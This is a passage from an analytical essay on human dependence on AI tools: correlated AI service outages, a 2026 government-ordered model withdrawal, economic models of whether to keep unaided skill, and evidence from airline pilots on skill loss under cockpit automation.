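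The EU's Digital Markets Act gives individual users a broader right to take their data elsewhere, continuously and free of charge. The act applies only to services that the Commission names when it designates a very large platform as a gatekeeper, so users of an AI assistant benefit only if the assistant is covered. Clifford Chance (2025) reported that a wider review of EU digital law could lead to changes in this act too.

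Neither law can transfer a user's habits to a new system. Someone who exports two years of conversations may still have to learn where the new system tends to misread a contract. A right to switch providers is also of little use if the new provider is down too.

### When the alternatives fail together

Suppose Tomas has accounts with three AI providers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, the chance that all three are down at once is

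0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This is one in a million, or about half a minute a year. Now suppose that half of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that hits all three, such as a fault at a cloud company they all rent computers from. Each provider is still down about 1% of the time, 0.5% because of the shared cause and about 0.5% for reasons of its own. The chance that all three are down is now

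0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.005

This comes to about 44 hours a year. Opening a fourth account, or even a tenth, would hardly help, because the shared cause is responsible for nearly all of that time. This is common-mode failure, and Tomas could not detect it from any single provider's record, since each provider is down 1% of the time whether or not their outages share a cause.

Real outages sometimes cluster. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had interruptions within the same few hours. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) adds that outside monitors also recorded a shorter spell of failures in Google's Gemini developer interface. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the services failed independently and as rarely as in the example. But the interruptions may have been partial, may not have overlapped exactly, and have no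 established common cause. One outage could also have contributed to another without any shared equipment, if users who lost one service switched to another and overloaded it.

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports 6 such days for AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). This concentration mildly supports the access view, since a Claude user with an account on another service could probably have worked on many of those days. However, the totals are based on complaints and don't show how long the failures lasted or how often different services failed at the same time.

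The outages of November 2026 came close together but do not appear to have been a common-mode failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble the next day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

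One outage, at the NSA, was indirectly connected with AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to security patching that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped find those flaws. Urgent patching could itself cause simultaneous outages if thousands of organisations install the same fix in the same week.

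Microsoft's outage also shows that a failure at one supplier can remove several of a person's options at once. It interrupted the AI assistant Copilot along with Outlook and Teams, so an office worker who lost Copilot may also have lost the usual ways of asking a colleague for help.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

A government order can also make several models unavailable at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more restricted model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. It restored global access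 to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Most Fable 5 users could switch to another model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected, so the easiest option was an older model from the same company. Programmers on OpenRouter could also switch easily to another company, because OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 appeared to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose to 6.7%. But total traffic was growing, so the amount of text sent to Anthropic's models fell by only about 5%.

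This is weak evidence for the access view. A new open-weight version of GLM came out on 16 June, so the launch may explain more of its growth than the order does. The analysis also puts GLM's starting share at zero, but its own daily figures imply between 1% and 2%. And people had been able to use Fable 5 for three days, which is hardly long enough to build a business around it or lose the ability to work without it. Withdrawing a tool that people had used for three years would be a much harder test. OpenRouter's customers are also among the best prepared for a withdrawal, because they can switch models by changing a setting, which an employee whose firm approves only one AI tool can't do.

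Some people had no comparable choice even in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. When the government lifted the order, it confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, so a security team in Warsaw, for example, would still have had no access. Anthropic argued that other public models could already do what had alarmed the government. This may be true of the few minor flaws shown in the demonstration, but that doesn't mean another model could have replaced Mythos 5 in all of a defender's work.

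*Quantitative Analysis* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Anyone who planned to switch from one American laboratory to another as a backup was therefore relying on two companies subject to the same government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework. An order to Anthropic or OpenAI could not remove an open-weight model from the disk of someone who had already downloaded it.

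The episode seems to have made customers think harder about leaving. According to Fortune (2026), potential customers, especially in Europe, concluded that they needed fall-back options, and many more American companies began talking about open-source models. In July, the software developer Willison (2026) urged Anthropic to keep Fable permanently available on its subscription plans, arguing that OpenAI was winning users because access was uncertain. If Willison was right, this was an example of Hirschman's mechanism.

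### Leaving one AI for another

Most of these moves were from one AI system to another, and someone who sees unassisted ability as the real exit option can reply that this is not leaving AI. Tomas's exit value is 17 for leaving his provider and −3 for leaving AI. The first number is relevant when a provider raises its price, and the second when a client insists on human work or when all the leading models misread the same clause because they learned from similar text. Lively competition between AI companies also does little to address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions will stop needing people.

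Advocates of access can answer that the freelancer is an alternative to AI, and that a society only needs enough people who can summarise a contract unaided, just as it needs enough farmers. But freelancers also use AI and may lose the skill, as some researchers fear doctors will. If the freelancer's unaided score fell from 88 to 75, hiring her would be worth 39 points to Tomas after her fee, less than the 45 he can score on his own. He might not find out in time, because her work with AI would look as good as before.

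Even if professionals keep their skill, there may be too few of them to help everyone at once. If 1,000 people in a town each use AI for a contract every day, and ten freelancers who can work without it each have time for five extra contracts a day, any one of the 1,000 could normally switch to a freelancer. But if every AI service failed at once, the freelancers could help only 50 people that day. The other 950 would go without, even though each could truthfully have listed a freelancer as an alternative. People who can do the work themselves can still do it however many others need help.

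To compare own skill with a second provider, call β the share of the main tool's outages in which the best alternative is also unavailable, and let *q* be the chance that the person's own work would be acceptable. If the alternative is good enough whenever it is available, own skill is the better protection during an outage when

*q* > 1 − β

In the example with a shared cause, the second provider is also down in about half of the first provider's outages (β ≈ 0.5), so someone who succeeds unaided six times in ten is safer working unaided than relying on a second account. If outages were independent, β would be 0.01, and the person would have to succeed unaided more than 99 times in 100 for that to be true. Researchers could calculate β for AI services from providers' logs of outage start and end times, but they couldn't do this for freelancers.

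Researchers who followed users through a steep price rise to test unaided scores could also record what switching cost each person and who went without AI, which OpenRouter's traffic does not show. An experiment could give some volunteers a second AI account with their data already copied across, and give others the same number of hours of unaided practice. With everyone's consent, the researchers would then switch off the main tool on some days and all AI on others. The access view would be much stronger if the volunteers with a second account did at least as well as those who had practised when only the main tool was off, and if real failures seldom affected every service at once. If the volunteers with a second account did badly without any AI, and days without any AI turned out to be fairly common, a second account would be a poor substitute for practice.

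## The view that losing a skill can be a reasonable trade

To raise his unaided score from 45 back to 60 and keep it there, Tomas would have to write summaries by hand in hours he could spend on other clients, or on learning to negotiate contracts as well as summarise them. Some people would advise against this. They think assisted performance is what matters, because clients almost always receive assisted work, and a skill he needs on two days in a hundred may never be worth the hours it takes to keep.

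Practising on real work also makes that work worse. A contract summary that Tomas writes by hand to stay in form scores 45 instead of 80, and the client gains nothing from his improvement. A doctor practising this way would read some patients' scans without a tool that finds more tumours. Exercises avoid that harm but take extra hours. Few drivers can ride a horse, and making them all learn would be absurd, even though cars do break down. Someone who holds this view can accept that every lost skill is a loss and still think that many aren't worth what it takes to keep them.

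### Writing and arithmetic

Plato described a trade of this kind in the *Phaedrus*, around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth, who has invented writing, promises King Thamus that it will improve the Egyptians' memory. Thamus replies that it will weaken their memory, because people who rely on writing will stop exercising it, and that they will seem wise while knowing little. He is predicting deskilling, and also that good assisted performance will hide it.

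Relying on writing probably did weaken some older skills. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia who composed long poems as they performed them. Lord later reported that singers who began memorising fixed texts from songbooks tended to lose the ability to compose. But writing let people keep accounts, compare laws and pass on far more than anyone could memorise, and hardly anyone would give it up to get the older skill back.

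Writing is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Nobody can reprice or withdraw a book already on the shelf, and a reader still has to judge what it says. Socrates complains that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. An AI system answers questions, which meets his complaint but also makes it easier for people to leave the judging to the system.

The evidence on calculators is better, because researchers compared pupils who used them with pupils who did not. In a 1986 meta-analysis of 79 research reports, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils could even improve them. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington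 found gains when pupils could use calculators in tests as well as lessons. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills.

These results are reassuring about calculators, but they don't show that losing arithmetic is harmless, because most of the pupils kept the skill and their schools went on teaching it. The fourth-grade result suggests that a tool does more harm when pupils start using it before they have learned the skill. The studies also followed children at school, not adults who had used a calculator for twenty years.

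### When the unaided result is poor anyway

If an AI tool is far better than any person, even a perfectly preserved skill may be a poor alternative to it, an argument that hardly arose with calculators. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. If a hospital spent heavily to preserve its physicians' ability to diagnose without AI, and they performed like those in the study, they would still be wrong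 on nearly two-thirds of the hardest cases.

The simulation left out much of what a hospital does. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists. A hospital without AI would send a baffling case to specialists. Nobody examined a patient, and the study did not measure treatment or recovery. The journal picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy, so these cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

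The gap was smaller in a separate study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. That study included real past patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The two studies used different AI systems and different cases, so the use of real patients may not explain the smaller gap.

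The 47-point difference on the hard cases compares an AI working alone with a physician working alone, so it isn't an assistance gap either. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. If physicians with AI score much below 83%, they get only part of the benefit that was supposed to make up for losing their skill.

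The argument also rests on the wrong comparison for a day when the system is down. The choice then is between a physician who is right 36% of the time and one whose skill has slipped to, say, 20%, who would miss 16 more diagnoses in every hundred cases. The AI's lead is a good reason to use it whenever it works, but the value of a fallback depends on how often people need it and how much better it is than having none. The lead makes practice pointless only where even full skill falls below the acceptable standard, as Ruth's 60 would if her clients insisted on 75.

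### Skill as an investment

Singh and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model of a firm that decides how much work to leave to an AI. The worker's skill *s* and the AI's capability *α* are each the share of a standard workload that the worker or the AI would complete correctly alone. The AI fails, or cannot be used, with probability *π*. The firm chooses an engagement level *h*, from 0 (the AI does everything it can) to 1 (the worker is fully involved), and *δ* is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. For a worker who is less good than the AI,

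output when the AI works = *α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)

output when the AI fails = *s*

Since *s* is below *α*, engaging the worker lowers output whenever the AI works. Expected revenue weights the two cases by their probabilities, with *λ* for the workload and *R* for the revenue per correct task:

revenue = *λR*[(1 − *π*)(*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)) + *πs*]

What the firm gets in return is skill in the next period. With *γ* for the erosion rate and *φ* for the learning rate,

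next skill = *s* − *γ*(1 − *h*)(1 − *π*)(*α* − *s*) + *φhπ*(1 − *π*)(*α* − *s*)

The first term after *s* is what the worker forgets while the AI does the job, and the second is what the worker learns by being involved. Learning requires both a working AI to learn from and some failures to practise on. The two terms cancel when *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*), so a more reliable AI makes the skill less necessary but also harder to maintain. At the rates in one of the paper's illustrations (*γ* = 0.3, *φ* = 0.5), the worker needs an engagement level of 0.57 to keep skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time, and 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time.

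Suppose Tomas starts at 0.60 and the AI alone would reach 0.80, with failures 5% of the time. Left out entirely, he falls to 0.543 in one period. Fully engaged, he edges up to 0.605. With *δ* = 0.05, engaging him costs the firm about 0.0095 of a workload now. His extra 0.062 of skill is useful next period only if the AI fails, so it is worth about 0.003. The firm lets the skill go. In general, raising engagement pays as long as

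*β*(*φπ*₁ + *γ*)(*λRπ*₂ − *W*′) > *λRδ*

where *β* discounts the future, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the failure probabilities now and next period, and *W*′ is the extra wage that a little more skill commands. Ignoring wages, the AI would have to fail about 16% of the time next period before engaging Tomas paid. The AI's future capability does not appear in the condition at all, because in this model a worker's skill matters next period only when the AI is off.

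These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Singh and colleagues count only one later period, so a firm that looked further ahead would have more reason to keep Tomas in practice. They also assume that skill erodes in proportion to how much better the AI is than the worker. This simplifies the math but needs evidence.

Workers who change jobs take their skill with them, which changes a firm's incentive to build it. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm to their model and let workers choose between the two each period. If workers give little weight to how much skill a job builds, a firm bears the whole cost of keeping its worker engaged but can expect only about half of the later profit. It therefore invests no more than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and usually less. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point in 1962 about training that is useful to any employer.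 In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one firm builds skill and the other free-rides, and the free-rider earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47).

The opposite can happen if workers care a lot about skill. Firms may then offer engaging work to attract them, but mainly to those who are already almost as good as the AI, which probably excludes Tomas.

### Hours of upkeep

Tomas can do a simpler calculation for himself. Keeping his skill pays if

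hours of upkeep × value of an hour < days without any tool × chance his own work is acceptable × cost of a failed day

Suppose staying in practice takes him 25 hours a year, which costs 1,000 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. His unassisted work is then acceptable eight times in ten, whereas it would never be acceptable if he fell out of practice. He works 250 days a year, and his AI tool is down on 1% of them. These figures are all invented, since nobody seems to have measured them for work like his.

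| Tomas's situation | Days a year without any tool | Value of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| One AI account, a failed day costs $300 | 2.5 | $600 |
| One AI account, a failed day costs $600 | 2.5 | $1,200 |
| The same, with a second account | 1.25 | $600 |
| The same, with a 1 in 20 yearly chance of losing all AI for 60 working days | 4.25 | $2,040 |
| The same, but he could relearn the skill in 10 days | 1.75 | $840 |

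A second account that removes half of the bad days saves him 750 dollars a year, so if it costs 240 it is a better buy than practice. A small chance of a long interruption makes practice the better buy, because it adds three expected days of interruption a year. If he could relearn the skill quickly, the second account would be better again, since practice would then save him only the first ten days of a long interruption. Whether practice is worth its cost can therefore depend on how long interruptions last and how fast the skill returns, and Tomas is unlikely to know either. The average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. Sixty failed days would cost him 36,000 dollars, and he might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that, as people do when they insure a house.

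Some professions require a minimum amount of practice to maintain a skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American requirement that a licensed reactor operator work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, which is at least 224 hours a year. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. The yearly minimum is far more than 25 hours, but operators meet it by doing their ordinary job. Maintaining a skill takes much more extra time once the ordinary job no longer exercises it.

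### Guarantees as evidence of skill

Clients might pay more for a firm that has kept its skill, but they see only the finished work, and with AI every firm's work looks good. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, proposes that a firm could show its skill by promising to pay when an AI error gets through. Suppose the AI fails in 2% of jobs and each firm pledges 10,000 dollars for each failure it misses. A firm that still catches 80% of failures expects to pay 40 dollars a job, and one that catches 20% expects to pay 160. If clients pay between 40 and 160 dollars extra per job for the pledge, only the skilled firm can expect to profit from making it.

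Insurance can make the pledge uninformative to the client, because an insurer that charged both firms the same 100 dollars would leave them with equal costs. Bauer shows that an insurer's money widens the range of jobs on which one guarantee can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones only to the extent that the insurer audits their practice. A companion paper, *The Institutional Window* (2026), adds that whether a pledge works also depends on the law. A pledge that works in a German software contract may be void in Britain, not worth enforcing in America, and irrelevant in German child protection, where the state takes on the liability. This is theory from an author at a compliance firm, and it is not yet known whether clients would read guarantees this way. If they did, Tomas's employer would have a reason to pay to keep up his skills that Singh and colleagues leave out.

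### Who notices, who decides and who pays

The trade is easiest to defend when the person who gives up the skill also gets the benefit and bears the risk. But people often don't know they are making the trade, so they haven't agreed to it. Tomas can't tell from his daily work how far his unaided score has dropped. Doctors in a colonoscopy study found fewer growths unaided after AI became routine, and people are often poor judges of their own skill.

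Sometimes the employer decides whether a worker keeps a skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm sets the worker's engagement level, which affects the worker's skill and therefore their future wage, so a choice that is right for the firm can leave the worker poorer. They note that some employers do protect skill. Shell, for example, requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI on it. But if a firm sends every contract through AI first, its employees can stay in practice only in their own time, and it would be odd to call the loss of skill their choice.

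The hardest objection concerns people outside the arrangement altogether. Gan and Gan study what they call verification capacity, the ability of people to detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker that usually helps them. They simulate organisations that are identical except for the quality of the checker:

| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
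| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed over a long period | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Errors missed during interruptions | 23.0% | 41.3% |

In this simulation, the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice entirely, even though it bears all the losses from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill. It stops because human expertise adds less when the checker is so good. Gan and Gan's model differs from that of Singh and colleagues, in which people contribute to later output only when the AI fails.

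The trade looks reasonable on the long-run figures because the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors overall. This assumes that errors are no more common during interruptions than at other times. That would be false if a faulty software update disabled the checker and introduced new errors, or if an attacker waited for an outage. The organisation can also protect itself without more skill by accepting more false alarms. If it accepts them on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, its detection rate at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. Requiring it to keep enough skill to detect half of all errors during any interruption would raise its costs by about 15%.

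This changes when somebody else suffers the errors. With a medium-quality checker, an organisation that bears the full harm detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23%. The second organisation's accounts would show a sensible saving, but the patients or users harmed by the missed errors would have had no say.

Verification capacity is also partly a shared good, though Gan and Gan do not put it in those terms. Suppose twenty firms use the same AI to check their software. If one keeps engineers who find and report a flaw the AI missed, the other nineteen benefit without paying for them. Each firm does best if another keeps the engineers, so perhaps none will. In that case, nobody could tell whether the AI's output was still sound, including customers who need to know before deciding whether to leave. Liability would help, and so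 could a public body that paid for a reserve of practised people, and neither requires everyone to keep the skill.

### When letting go is an informed choice

Someone who gives up a skill makes an informed choice if they know roughly how well they perform without the tool and how quickly that is changing, which they usually need a test to find out. They also need some idea of how often and for how long the tool could be unavailable, and an alternative that would not disappear along with it. If they plan to relearn the skill when they need it, they must be able to manage without it while they relearn. Gan and Gan calculate that if a tenth of a skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to help, people need to start 37% above the required level to stay above it until then. The choice must be theirs rather than an employer's, and anyone else whom a failure would harm should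 have agreed to the choice or be protected from the harm. Enough people somewhere must still be able to tell whether the tool's answers are right.

Adults who have given up long division meet these conditions easily. Calculators are cheap and rarely all fail at once, a rough estimate catches most mistakes, and schools still teach the method. Tomas could meet most of the conditions by taking an unaided test every year, keeping a second account, and telling his clients what he would do without either account. A hospital that lets its physicians' diagnostic skill fade must show much more, because patients cannot test the physicians and would be the ones to suffer if the system failed.

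## Does automation erode ability? Evidence from airline pilots

Airlines faced the hospital's problem decades ago, so researchers have been testing pilots without automation for much longer than they have been testing people without AI. The results differ between hand-eye skill and cognitive skill. Hand-eye skill is the ability to read the instruments and move the controls so that the aircraft holds its course, height and speed. Cognitive skill includes knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

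### A Boeing 747 with the automation off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation in steps. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours each. All had trained to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with every aid switched off. None still practised navigating without the flight computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

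In the hand-eye test, the pilots followed a stored route with the autopilot, by hand with two aids, and by hand without them. The aids were an autothrottle, which sets engine power, and a flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer. On arrivals flown by hand without the aids, the pilots left their assigned course in 1 case out of 48, missed their altitude by more than 300 feet in 5, and missed their speed by more than 10 knots in 7. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 1 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

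Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. On the missed approach, when a pilot gives up a landing and climbs away, they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only 2 of 32 with both off. Casner and colleagues also saw a weaker sign of this pattern on the arrival, and suspected that pilots did not fully understand the autothrottle when they used it without the autopilot.

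The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by charts and ground radio beacons instead of the flight computer. They still knew how to work the equipment (15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly), but they had trouble keeping track of the procedure. Four never set the final course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading for the missed approach. Only one of the 16 pilots made no scored error.

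The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then introduced three faults:

| Pilots out of 16 who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

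Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem before it affected the flight. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the false airspeed readings set off the stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only 5 added power, and half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more. Those who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggested that airline training covers a few familiar failures and may not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

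About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts had wandered 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings (r = .76), but they held course, height and speed as well as the others. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing may lose the ability to do the same work themselves. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Tiredness or lower ability might also cause both the wandering thoughts and the errors.

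The study had no results from the same pilots twenty years earlier, or from pilots who had spent their careers in older aircraft. It therefore shows that the tested pilots' skills were weak, but not whether or how much they had declined. Some decline is likely, because all 16 pilots remembered receiving a good deal of training in beacon navigation.

### What people lose when they stop flying

Other researchers did test people before and after, though mostly people who had stopped flying altogether. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in a simulator, gave one group twice as much training, and retested both after four months. The trainees had forgotten a significant part of the procedures. Their control of the aircraft had declined only in some respects, and never by enough to matter in practice.

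In *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, Gawron (2019) adds that one group had 5 training trials and the other had 10, and that the group with more training stayed ahead throughout. The loss was greater for emergency procedures than for those used in active flying. Gawron also describes a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge of simulated spacecraft control. Without practice, people's control of the craft held up fairly well for three months, but their command of the procedures had deteriorated badly after one month.

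These experiments found the same division as Casner and colleagues, which makes it more likely that the 747 pilots' weakness in navigation was partly forgetting. They are less help with the hand-eye result, because a skill that survives four months of disuse may not survive ten years of it. However, the 747 pilots had learned their hand-eye skills far more thoroughly than anyone could in ten trials.

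Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, measured decline directly by testing Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employees when they qualified as private pilots and repeating the same 29 flight tasks after 8, 16 and 24 months. Among those who had no further training, the error rate rose by 26.6 percentage points in the first eight months. It rose by only 5.8 points among those who spent about 40 flying hours in that period learning to fly on instruments. The extra training delayed the loss rather than preventing it, as this second group's error rate rose by another 21.5 points over the next eight months, when they had little more instrument training.

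Many of the errors were cognitive or procedural. At the last check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control. The untrained group had only seven members at the eight-month check, and all the pilots were near-beginners who then flew very little. The study therefore tested the effects of disuse without automation, and it cannot show what happens to a captain who flies every week but leaves most of the work to a computer.

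### Recent practice and total experience

If automation weakens skill by taking away practice, airline pilots who fly by hand less often should be worse at it. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline who had just passed their annual licence check. They flew an approach by hand in a simulator with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner rated 22% of them as merely tolerable.

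Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed (r = −.44), while total flying hours had no significant relationship with performance. Ebbatson compared recent hand flying with some 70 measures of performance, so about four would have looked significant by chance. Twelve did, all in the expected direction. But the explanation may be that pilots who fly well choose to fly by hand more often.

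That explanation is weaker when the airline's schedule decides how much practice a pilot gets. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers at a large European airline. They chose pilots at random and had the airline roster them for the test, because fairly skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. After a planned autopilot failure, each pilot had to fly by hand along a radio beam down to the runway.

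| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Own landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots outside the licensing limits | 7 | 2 |

The captains had more than four times as much experience as the other pilots but flew worse. So few pilots broke the limits that the difference in how many did might be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviation from the correct descent path was also more than twice as large. However, the captains were twenty years older and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, so the groups differed in more than practice.

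*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) extended the comparison to 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both fleets. The best predictor of performance was whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul. Recent practice predicted skill better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul first officers also had more trouble than short-haul first officers, so the captains' age cannot fully explain the gap, though the difference between the aircraft remains a possible explanation.

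Both fleets in the paper fly highly automated Airbuses, but their pilots differ in how often they land. The study is therefore good evidence that skill fades without practice. It supports the subtitle's claim that flight deck automation is the cause only if we assume that automation is what removes the practice. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, makes a more direct comparison. Pilots accustomed to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than those who were not.

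Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 American airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on raw instruments without a briefing. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline licence. Average grades ranged from 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-off, although none of the pilots had disagreed with a survey statement that they could fly a similar series of manoeuvres this way. Pilots of large long-haul aircraft did no worse than pilots of smaller ones, who make many more landings, which does not fit the idea that skills fade without practice. Gillen suggests that the long-haul pilots' longer experience of older aircraft made up for their lack of practice. The test may also have been too coarse to find a moderate difference, since it compared 12 pilots with 18 on a five-point scale. Gillen had no baseline, so the low grades, like the 747 results,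 show that the pilots' skills were weak but not whether they had declined.

Based on these studies, pilots probably lose some ability, especially cognitive ability, when automation replaces their practice. Nobody seems to have measured the same airline pilots before and after years of automated flying, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### What regulators did

In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. That July, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. Investigators concluded that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the plane slow too much and failed to abandon the landing properly. In November, the FAA published a rule requiring pilots to practice more hand flying in simulators, including stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to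 comply. Unreliable airspeed readings had brought 15 of Casner's 16 pilots close to a stall.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had checked this figure across the industry. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. None specified how long pilots should practise flying by hand in their initial simulator training.

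The auditors also learned that a regular test may not measure unassisted performance. FAA rules allowed varying levels of automation in pilots' evaluations, and one examiner told them that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA replied that it had always required pilots to train and be tested in flying by hand, and that its new rule added to those requirements. The auditors answered that the agency had not explained how it knew the additions were enough.

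RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, later measured manual flying using flight data from three large airlines. Pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Five minutes is about 4% of a two-hour flight, so the FAA's estimate of 90% automation may have been too low. If pilots got five minutes of practice with every landing, the short-haul first officers in the German study would have had about 83 minutes in a month and the long-haul captains about 17.

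The FAA returned to the subject in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which asked airlines to permit and encourage flying by hand, at times for a whole departure or arrival and possibly a whole flight. But it advised them against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number. This was reasonable, because none of the studies identifies how much practice is enough. Ebbatson's pilots flew between 0 and 10 approaches by hand in a month, and those who flew more tended to do better, but the results don't show a safe minimum.

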